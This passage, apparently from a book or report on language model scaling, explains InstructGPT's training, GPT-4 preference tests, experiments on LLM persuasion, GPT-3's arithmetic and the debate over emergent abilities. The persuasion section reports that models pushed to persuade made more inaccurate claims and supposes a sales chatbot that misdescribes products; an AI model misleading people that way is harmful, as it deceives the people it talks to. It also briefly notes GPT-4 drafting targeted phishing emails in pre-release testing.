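OpenAI then trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. In one of the datasets, nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of text and another 11% asked for ideas, so the work resembled a copywriter's. About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, supplied the human judgements.

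In the first stage, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts, each paired with a good answer written by a contractor. They used the usual method of predicting the next token. After this stage, the model already tended to answer a request instead of continuing its text.

Next came rankings. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors put between four and nine machine-written answers in order from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so each one yields many comparisons. The researchers used them to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward. The difference between two rewards gives the probability that a contractor would prefer answer A to answer B:

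P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

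The last stage was reinforcement learning, and it needed no further human answers. The model responded to prompts from a third set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The danger is that the reward model is only an imitation of the contractors' taste. With enough training, the language model can come to produce text that scores well but that no contractor would like. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

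score = reward − β × log(p_new / p_old)

In this formula, p_new is the probability the model now gives the response, p_old is the probability the model from the demonstration stage gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The more likely a response has become, the more reward it needs to offset the penalty. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary text prediction because the new training had lowered scores on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation.

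### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

To test the result, the contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose requests had not been part of the training data. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters. This remained true when the researchers added examples to GPT-3's input to help it follow instructions. (Two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for the best examples.)

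When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The examples closed part of the gap, which suggests that the base model already had some of the ability but that it was hard to bring out.

InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in two of the abilities needed to write a marketing email. It more often obeyed explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. It also made things up less often on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, 21% of the time compared with 41% for GPT-3. These rates combine results from several model sizes, so they do not show whether a larger model makes things up less often.

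Ouyang and colleagues tested two obvious objections to the comparison. Customers had written most of the prompts for an early InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts they had sent to GPT-3. The judges might also have favored a model that had learned their taste, but a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences.

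So for someone who wants a short text that follows instructions, post-training helped more than a 135-fold increase in parameters. The small model may still have known less than the large one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Brown and colleagues' news experiment had also shown that a base model of that size could already write passable short prose, so post-training had an existing ability to build on.

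Scale does not seem to have been the dominant factor in improving marketing copy, at least once models were large enough to write fluently. Planned Obsolescence argued that scale had been "by far the biggest factor" in the improvement of language models, with post-training and similar work contributing less, and that may be right for abilities that depend on knowledge.

### GPT-4 and user preferences

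OpenAI ran a similar test when it released GPT-4. It took 5,214 prompts that users had submitted to ChatGPT or through the API, generated one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, and asked human judges which was closer to what the user would have wanted. The judges preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts. They saw the two responses in random order and were not told which model wrote each one. OpenAI left out sensitive requests and very short or very common ones.

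Both models had post-training, so having it cannot explain the result, but a difference in its quality might, because OpenAI changed the post-training along with the model's scale and data. The prompts also covered whatever users asked for, so a judge could prefer GPT-4 because it got a fact right or because its email was better written. The single percentage does not separate these reasons.

Invented facts became rarer. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at keeping to the information in its prompt. Some of that gain came from post-training, in which OpenAI used data from ChatGPT to reduce this kind of error.

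The same skills are useful for phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving away a password or money. Security experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release found that it could draft realistic, targeted phishing emails if it had background information about the target. It was poor at factual tasks such as identifying targets, and the experts did not think that, by itself, it improved on what attackers could already do.

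### Does a bigger model persuade more people?

A paid judge's preference for an email is not evidence that the email would lead anyone to buy. To find out whether a text changes readers' minds, researchers have to compare the answers of people who read it with those of people who did not. Some of the largest experiments of this kind are about politics, and they measure agreement with an opinion rather than clicks or sales.

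*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them all the same instruction training so that differences in post-training would not obscure the effect of size. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, for a total of 720 messages. Participants read one message or none, then rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

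A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. Each extra point takes about 2.2 times as many parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need 8 billion more to gain a point, and a 300-billion-parameter model roughly 360 billion more. The two largest models were not significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by humans.

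Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why larger models were more persuasive. Messages persuaded more when they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Longer, more readable or more emotional messages were not reliably more persuasive. After the researchers adjusted for whether messages met those three basic requirements, model size no longer made a significant difference. The smallest models were unpersuasive largely because they failed to meet them, while the largest already met them perfectly and so had little to gain from being larger. The researchers warn that this explanation is tentative, because they had not planned the analysis in advance and could not vary message quality independently of the models.

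If they are right, persuasion in a short message depends mostly on writing fluently and following the brief. A model needs a certain scale to do both, but that scale is small compared with GPT-3's or GPT-4's.

### Conversation, training and accuracy

Unlike an email, a chatbot can answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much several changes added to the persuasive effect.

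| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model trained on persuasion (open Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.43 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |

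Scale helps here, and the estimate is similar (1.83 points) for the models that the researchers post-trained identically. The estimate also fits the earlier experiment fairly well. If a developer splits the compute as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, ten times the compute means about 3.2 times the parameters, which would add about 1.5 points at the 2024 slope.

But the two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale, differed in persuasiveness by more than twice the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The reward model raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. As with InstructGPT, training for the specific purpose made up for a very large difference in size.

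The gains in persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but the more claims they made, the larger the share that tended to be wrong. When instructed to use information, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves do not seem to have helped, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Still, a company that trains a sales chatbot only to persuade could well end up with one that misdescribes its products.

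Argyle et al. (2025) found that tailored messages and dialogues were not much more persuasive than one generic message. The British study, which had a far larger sample, found much the same for tailoring but not for dialogue. Its result on dialogue is probably more reliable.

### Persuasion in 2026

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment from October 2026, which assigned 835 Americans to read texts by GPT-4, texts by one of three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, or neutral texts. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than the neutral ones did. Training the small model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. A further stage of training on preferences added almost nothing.

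The result for GPT-4 is surprising, because GPT-4 Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive in the 2024 experiment. With about 167 people in each group, Dalmiere and colleagues had designed their study to detect a difference of roughly 0.33 standard deviations, and they could easily have missed a smaller one. Both they and the researchers who ran the British experiments found that training for persuasion can work, but their results differ on which kind does. In the British experiments, imitating successful conversations did not significantly increase persuasion, but choosing replies with a reward model did.

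None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models in the British study date from spring 2025, and the study's curve predicts only about 3 more points from a hundredfold increase in compute. Better post-training could add more than that, but nobody has a comparable curve for it.

Dalmiere and colleagues also summarize research closer to marketing. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people, on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving, and found that ChatGPT's messages had significantly more influence when it tailored them to the reader's preferences. Tailoring may matter more in these areas than in politics. Singh and colleagues (2024) searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs of similar tweets that the same author had posted close together, one of which had received far more likes. They trained a small model on the 1.57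 million pairs they found, and it outdid GPT-4 at making text more persuasive. Likes are a poor measure of sales, and some of the differences between paired tweets must have been luck, but this is another case of a small model with the right training outperforming a much larger general one.

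## Arithmetic, and the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly

Beyond a fairly small size, larger models became more persuasive only slowly. In arithmetic, by contrast, the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI tested could do almost none of the harder sums, while the largest got many of them right. A sum has one correct answer, so marking it takes no judgment, but researchers still disagree about what these results mean. Some think language models acquire certain abilities suddenly, at a scale nobody could have foreseen. Others think much of the suddenness comes from how researchers mark the tests.

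### GPT-3's sums

Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic. They phrased the problems in plain English, such as "What is 98 plus 45?", and counted only exact answers as correct. In the few-shot version, the prompt began with 50 solved problems of the same kind. The models had no calculator and predicted the digits of an answer the same way they predict words.

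The table gives the few-shot results for all eight GPT-3 models, which OpenAI trained on the same amount of text.

| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 3-digit subtraction | 4-digit addition | 5-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0% |
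| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 0.35% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 0.65% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 9.2% | 0.40% | 0.05% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 94.2% | 25.5% | 9.3% |

Scores on three-digit addition are nearly flat over most of the range of model sizes. A 54-fold increase in parameters, from 125 million to 6.7 billion, raises them only from 0.15% to 0.9%. They then reach 8.4% at 13 billion parameters and 80.4% at 175 billion. Scores on longer sums are still near zero at 13 billion. On five-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model got one problem in 2,000 right (0.05%), while the full GPT-3 got 186 (9.3%).

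The jump is not clear-cut. Two-digit addition improved earlier, and the 13-billion-parameter model already got more than half of those sums right. There was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the jump covers a 13-fold increase in size. A 50-billion-parameter model might have scored somewhere in between, and the table would then show a steep slope rather than a sudden jump.

Accuracy also depended on the number of examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got 34.2% of three-digit additions right with no examples, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with 50. But the 13-billion-parameter model did better on two-digit addition with one example (73%) than with 50 (55.5%), so testing with a single prompt format can underestimate what a model can do.

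The 1.3-billion-parameter model, the closest in size to GPT-2, got fewer than one in twenty two-digit additions right. This suggests that GPT-2 could hardly add at all, although its training text was different.

GPT-3 was much weaker at other kinds of arithmetic. It correctly answered 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of problems that combine two operations on single digits, such as (2 × 4) × 6. The combined problems require an intermediate result, but GPT-3 had to give the final answer straight away.

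### Had GPT-3 memorized the answers?

GPT-3 could have memorized the answers, since the web contains many arithmetic problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit addition and subtraction problems in their test, written either with symbols (such as "+" and "=") or with words (such as "plus"). They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had solved about 1,600 of the additions and 1,880 of the subtractions, so memorization could explain very few of its correct answers.

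The search would have missed a sum laid out in a table or with its numbers in the opposite order. It also covered only three-digit problems. There are about a million possible three-digit additions but only about 10,000 two-digit ones, so a model could plausibly have memorized many of the two-digit ones.

GPT-3's mistakes are further evidence that it was calculating. Brown and colleagues noticed that it often failed to carry a 1. In 556 + 497, for example, dropping every carry gives 943 instead of 1,053. Someone working through a sum is much more likely to make that mistake than someone recalling the answer from a list.

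### The claim that abilities emerge

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected results like these from many earlier papers. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how changes in quantity can produce changes in kind.

On a graph of score against scale, the score for an emergent ability stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. Someone extrapolating from only the small models would not predict the ability. If abilities do emerge this way, a developer could train a larger model and find that it can do something, useful or dangerous, that no smaller model had shown any sign of.

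Wei and colleagues show eight such graphs, drawn from five families of models: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They also list the smallest scale at which each ability appeared, and the table gives some of these thresholds. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the three families' results on it cover different selections of topics.

| Ability | Model family | Training compute | Parameters |
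|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 13 billion |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 175 billion |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 175 billion |
| MMLU | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 280 billion |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 280 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 540 billion |

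These thresholds are rough. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit arithmetic at the 13-billion-parameter model, though it got fewer than one problem in ten right. Each family has few model sizes, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between the listed model and the next smaller one.

The threshold for a task also varies between models. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, but LaMDA models needed about 10²³, five times as much. Wei and colleagues also found 14 tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did little better than guessing, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did clearly better, though it was smaller and used less training compute. They suggest that PaLM had better training data, with more code and more languages, and mention that it processes numbers digit by digit. They conclude that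 scale is only one of several factors that can give a model an ability.

### A task that GPT-3 failed and PaLM passed

The best case for emergence in their collection is a test called Word in Context. A model reads two sentences containing the same word and must say whether it means the same thing in both. One example from the GPT-3 tests uses the word "outfitter". In one sentence an outfitter supplies a safari, and in the other a man buys boots from an outfitter before a walking holiday. The official answer is that the meanings differ.

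Guessing gets half of these questions right. GPT-3 scored 48.6% with one example in the prompt. With 32 examples it reached 55.3% on the development questions, but only 49.4% on the official test set. Chinchilla also did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested building a model of similar size that could read in both directions.

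That turned out to be unnecessary, because PaLM also reads from left to right and its 540-billion-parameter version performed well above chance. This version used about eight times GPT-3's training compute. The 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, did not show the ability. Both models belong to the same family, so differences between developers' methods are unlikely to explain the result.

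Here, flat results across several model families misled experienced researchers. This is among the clearest examples of a failed extrapolation, even if a more sensitive measure might have shown some improvement in the smaller models.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many jumps come from the choice of score. Their starting point is that loss falls smoothly with scale. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the probability of getting one token right is

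p = e^(−loss)

and this also rises smoothly. Most arithmetic tests, however, give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has k tokens and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability that the whole answer is right = p^k

Suppose that an answer has five digits and that each digit is one token.

| Probability that each digit is right | Loss per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Probability that all five are right |
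|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

As the probability of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1, but the score for complete answers rises more than tenfold. At the low end, real progress may not show in that score at all. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.2 does twice as well as random guessing, but it would get all five right only 0.03% of the time. On a test of 2,000 problems, the expected number of correct answers is less than one, so the model would probably score zero.

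The formula also works in reverse. If all the answers in GPT-3's five-digit addition test had five digits, the full model's score of 9.3% would correspond to a probability of about 0.62 per digit. The 13-billion-parameter model's single correct answer would correspond to about 0.22. An increase from 0.22 to 0.62 is still large, but much less startling than an increase from 1 correct answer to 186. (This is a rough illustration, because an estimate based on one correct answer is very uncertain and GPT-3's tokens can contain several digits.)

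Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are not independent. A missed carry, for example, can make more than one digit wrong. They use the formula to show the general shape of the effect.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They noted that exact-match scoring could make many small improvements look like a sudden one, and on six tasks they found that the loss improved among small models whose ordinary scores were still near chance. They thought exact-match scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, where the model does not have to produce a long answer.

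Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking also has an abrupt step, because the model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes the mark from 0 to 1. If the model is near that threshold on many questions, a small change in the model can produce a large change in its score.

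### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

They then tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, available through OpenAI's API, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, with two solved examples in the prompt. When the answers were marked in the usual way, scores showed the familiar jump on problems with four- or five-digit answers.

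Next they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If each digit is a token, answering 10440 instead of 10540 has an edit distance of one, and a wildly wrong answer might have a distance of five. By this measure the models improved steadily with size. Since the answers were the same, only the scoring had changed the shape of the curve.

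The researchers also kept the strict marking but used many more problems. On this larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence that the smaller GPT-3 models had some skill at arithmetic that the original test could not detect. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth. None of the four models tested had between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the results cannot rule out a sharp rise somewhere in that 26-fold gap.

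Brown and colleagues' word puzzles also fit the scoring explanation. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word whose letters had been moved around in a cycle, for example turning "lyinevitab" into "inevitably". The marking was as strict as for arithmetic, but the scores rose gradually, from 4.6% for the smallest model to 27.7% at 13 billion parameters and 37.9% at 175 billion. One possible reason is that a common word is often only one or two tokens long, so fewer tokens have to be right at once and a strict score distorts the curve less.

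Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the effect went beyond arithmetic by turning to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests and the source of many claimed emergent abilities. One of Wei's team had compiled a list of these abilities by hand, and more than 92% of them appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice marking. LaMDA's outputs were available, so the researchers rescored them, replacing multiple-choice marking with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The jumps disappeared.

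The researchers also created jumps on purpose. Small networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily with size when the researchers marked each image separately. When a network got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly, the same kind of steady improvement looked like a sudden new ability.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious, stating that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages. It explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

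### Does a smoother score settle the matter?

One reply is that people usually need the whole answer to be right. An invoice total with four of its five digits correct is still wrong, even though its edit distance from the true total is small. For someone using GPT-3 as a calculator, the ability to add three-digit numbers was absent at 6.7 billion parameters and mostly present at 175 billion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that what a score shows about mastery of the task matters, as well as its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that the best way to score a task may depend on what people want.

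This reply is correct, but it does not contradict the scoring argument, because a smooth improvement in the accuracy of each digit can produce a sharp improvement in usefulness. The disagreement matters more for forecasting, since a researcher who tracked only complete answers would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from but might have seen the improvement coming by tracking individual digits.

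There is also a dispute about whether the jumps really disappear. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, rejects the statement that they "evaporate". It lists tasks that it considers still discontinuous, including translation from French into English and questions about the periodic table. It also questions the rule that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. The rule divides the total change in score across a family by the typical change from one model to the next:

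emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ median step between neighbouring models

The survey describes the cut-off as a total change 100 times the median step. GPT-3's results show how much the classification depends on this cut-off. For three-digit addition, the total change is 80.25 points and the median step is 0.25, so the emergence score is 321, far above the cut-off. For two-digit addition, the total change is 98 points and the median step is 3, so the score is only about 33. The rule would therefore classify only three-digit addition as emergent, although the same models went from almost total failure to near or complete success on both tasks.

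An ability might also appear suddenly because the task needs several skills at once. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Michaud and colleagues (2023) that models learn language in many small, separate pieces, and that larger models learn more of them. Adding long numbers might require knowing the sums of single digits, lining up the columns and carrying. A model with two of these skills would still fail most problems. Schaeffer and colleagues think the idea deserves more study. It is compatible with their own explanation, since some jumps could come from missing skills and others from how answers are marked.

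### A threshold in loss instead of size

The most detailed evidence for real thresholds comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, suspected that model size was the wrong variable to plot abilities against. Like Chinchilla, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA was trained on more text than GPT-3, and it beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

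They therefore compared models by loss. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and evaluated them all on 12 tests. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested these three repeatedly during training. The others had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and much less training text.

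Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the tests, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and math word problems in English and Chinese), the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

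In symbols, if L is the loss and η the threshold, then

score above chance = 0 when L ≥ η, and f(L) when L < η

where f rises as the loss falls. This would explain why earlier researchers saw thresholds in size. When every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, the loss depends on the number of parameters N:

L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^α

E is the irreducible loss, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting the loss equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability should appear:

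N = N₀ ÷ (η − E)^(1/α)

Training on more or better text lowers the loss at a given model size, so a smaller model can reach the threshold. A fixed number of parameters was therefore never a reliable guide to when an ability would appear.

Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring method could explain the threshold. For MMLU and the Chinese exam, they replaced the usual marking with the probability the model gave to the right option, which can change smoothly, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, another measure that can change smoothly, did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain convincingly why this does not support Schaeffer and colleagues.

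The questions have four options. A model that knows nothing but always bets everything on one letter is right a quarter of the time, for a Brier score of 0, and wrong three-quarters of the time, for a score of 2. Its average is 1.5, and lower is better. If the model instead gives each option a probability of one quarter, its score is

(3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75

The model has halved its Brier score merely by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the subject. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the score did not improve past 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smooth curve can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to learn a task, just as strict marking can exaggerate it.

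Du and colleagues used smooth scores only for the multiple-choice exams, so the threshold for word problems could still be partly a result of all-or-nothing marking. Scores also rise gradually after 2.2, so the result does not show a sudden jump from failure to mastery. It does show that performance on harder tasks can stay flat before it starts to improve, which makes it difficult to extrapolate from earlier scores.

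The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models. Loss depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens, so comparing GPT-3's loss with this threshold wouldn't show whether GPT-3 should pass an exam. Du and colleagues also warn that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

More recent work has not ended the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and presents this as evidence that the models really reorganized. That would make sudden change possible in principle, but a change in the words a small model produces is very different from learning to add. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

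The scoring method probably explains much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, because the answers were several tokens long and the smaller models had some measurable skill. It explains the MMLU threshold less well, because the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used a smooth score.

### Writing out the steps

A model's performance on arithmetic also depends on whether it can write out the intermediate steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include these steps, and the model imitates them. Suppose an example asks how many rolls a bakery has left after making 12 trays of 8 rolls and selling 70 rolls. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 26, while a chain-of-thought prompt would first state that 12 × 8 = 96 and that 96 − 70 = 26.

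Writing out intermediate steps helps because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and every token passes through them once. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with many sequential steps may need a network with at least a corresponding number of layers. Once a model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and the model can use it to predict the next step.

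Long addition is also difficult because of the order in which a model writes digits. People add from right to left so that they know what to carry. A model that must answer immediately writes the leftmost digit first, although that digit may depend on a carry from the far right. Writing out the columns one by one before answering avoids this problem.

Chain-of-thought prompting seems to help only above a certain scale. In the LaMDA family, it did better than ordinary prompting on math word problems only from about 10²³ FLOP, with a model of 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues count this as emergence too, because a method that fails on small models can work on large ones.

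Training a model to write out steps can work at a far smaller scale. In an experiment that Wei and colleagues summarize, training LaMDA models to use a "scratchpad" for eight-digit addition began to help at 40 million parameters. GPT-3, with more than 4,000 times as many parameters, got under 10% of five-digit additions right without writing out steps. The two tests are not directly comparable, since the small models had special training and the benefit may have been modest at first. Even so, the scale at which a model can start to add long numbers depends heavily on how it learns to do so.

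Even when a model works through intermediate steps, the probabilities of getting each step right still multiply. If a solution has four steps and each is right 90% of the time, the final answer will be right only about 66% of the time, unless the model corrects its mistakes. At 98% per step, the figure is about 92%, so a modest gain in reliability can again produce a large gain in the final score.

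### Word problems: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems with numerical answers. The model has to work out which operations to perform and then carry them out. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 got 57.1% of the problems right and GPT-4 got 92.0%. The best result OpenAI found for an outside model with few-shot prompting was 58.8%, by Google's Minerva. A system based on Chinchilla, with training and answer selection designed for this benchmark, had reached 87.3%.

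GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is impressive, but the comparison is unfair. Both models had five examples in their prompts, but OpenAI lists chain-of-thought prompting only for GPT-4. Writing out the steps helps large models with this kind of problem, so GPT-3.5 might well have scored higher with the same prompt.

OpenAI also included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. Developers may train on this set, which is separate from the test questions used for scoring. It still gave GPT-4 practice with the style of the questions and their solutions, so its score partly reflects preparation for this particular test.

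Post-training does not explain GPT-4's high score, because OpenAI tested the base model on this benchmark. The gain could come from more compute, better data, the practice questions or the prompt, but the two scores are not enough to determine how much each contributed. GPT-4 missed only 8% of the questions, so GSM8K also became much less useful for comparing later models.

OpenAI left BIG-Bench out of GPT-4's reported results after discovering that parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. Many of the earlier claims about emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, so it might have offered a better way to see whether new abilities emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

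## School and professional exams

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Scores exist for all three generations, and, unlike with BIG-Bench, almost none of the test questions were in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 30 exams written for people. The best-known claim about GPT-4 is that it outscored nine out of ten test takers on one of these, the bar exam for American lawyers.

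### From GPT-2 to GPT-4 on MMLU

For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students collect 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right. People recruited online, without special knowledge of the subjects, got 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score on the real exams where they could find it and an educated guess elsewhere.

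Each prompt in this test names the subject, gives up to five solved questions, and ends with a new question and the word "Answer:". The researchers count whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the next token as its answer, so the model does not have to write anything.

| Model | Preparation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | Further training on multiple-choice questions | 32.4% |
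| GPT-3 Small (2.7 billion) | Examples in the prompt | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 Medium (6.7 billion) | Examples in the prompt | 24.9% |
| GPT-3 Large (13 billion) | Examples in the prompt | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | Examples in the prompt | 43.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Examples in the prompt | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | Examples in the prompt | 86.4% |

GPT-2 scored higher than GPT-3 models several times its size only because Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further for this kind of task. They used other collections of questions and some of MMLU's own practice questions. The GPT-3 models had no such training. Without it, GPT-2 would probably have scored about 25%, like the smaller GPT-3 models. Fine-tuning also helped UnifiedQA, a larger model with 11 billion parameters, which scored 48.9%, more than the full GPT-3.

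The sizes of the three smaller GPT-3 models are uncertain. OpenAI sold them under names such as Ada and Curie, and the sizes in the table are the researchers' own labels. Schaeffer and colleagues gave much smaller sizes for what appear to be the same models. With either set of sizes, only the largest model scores above chance, which is why Wei and colleagues count MMLU among their emergent abilities.

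A score of 43.9% overstates what GPT-3 knew, because some of its correct answers must have been lucky. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k)/4

Solving for k gives about 25% for GPT-3, 60% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4, compared with 86% for the estimated experts. The correction is crude because a test taker can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, but it shows the distance between the models better than the raw scores do.

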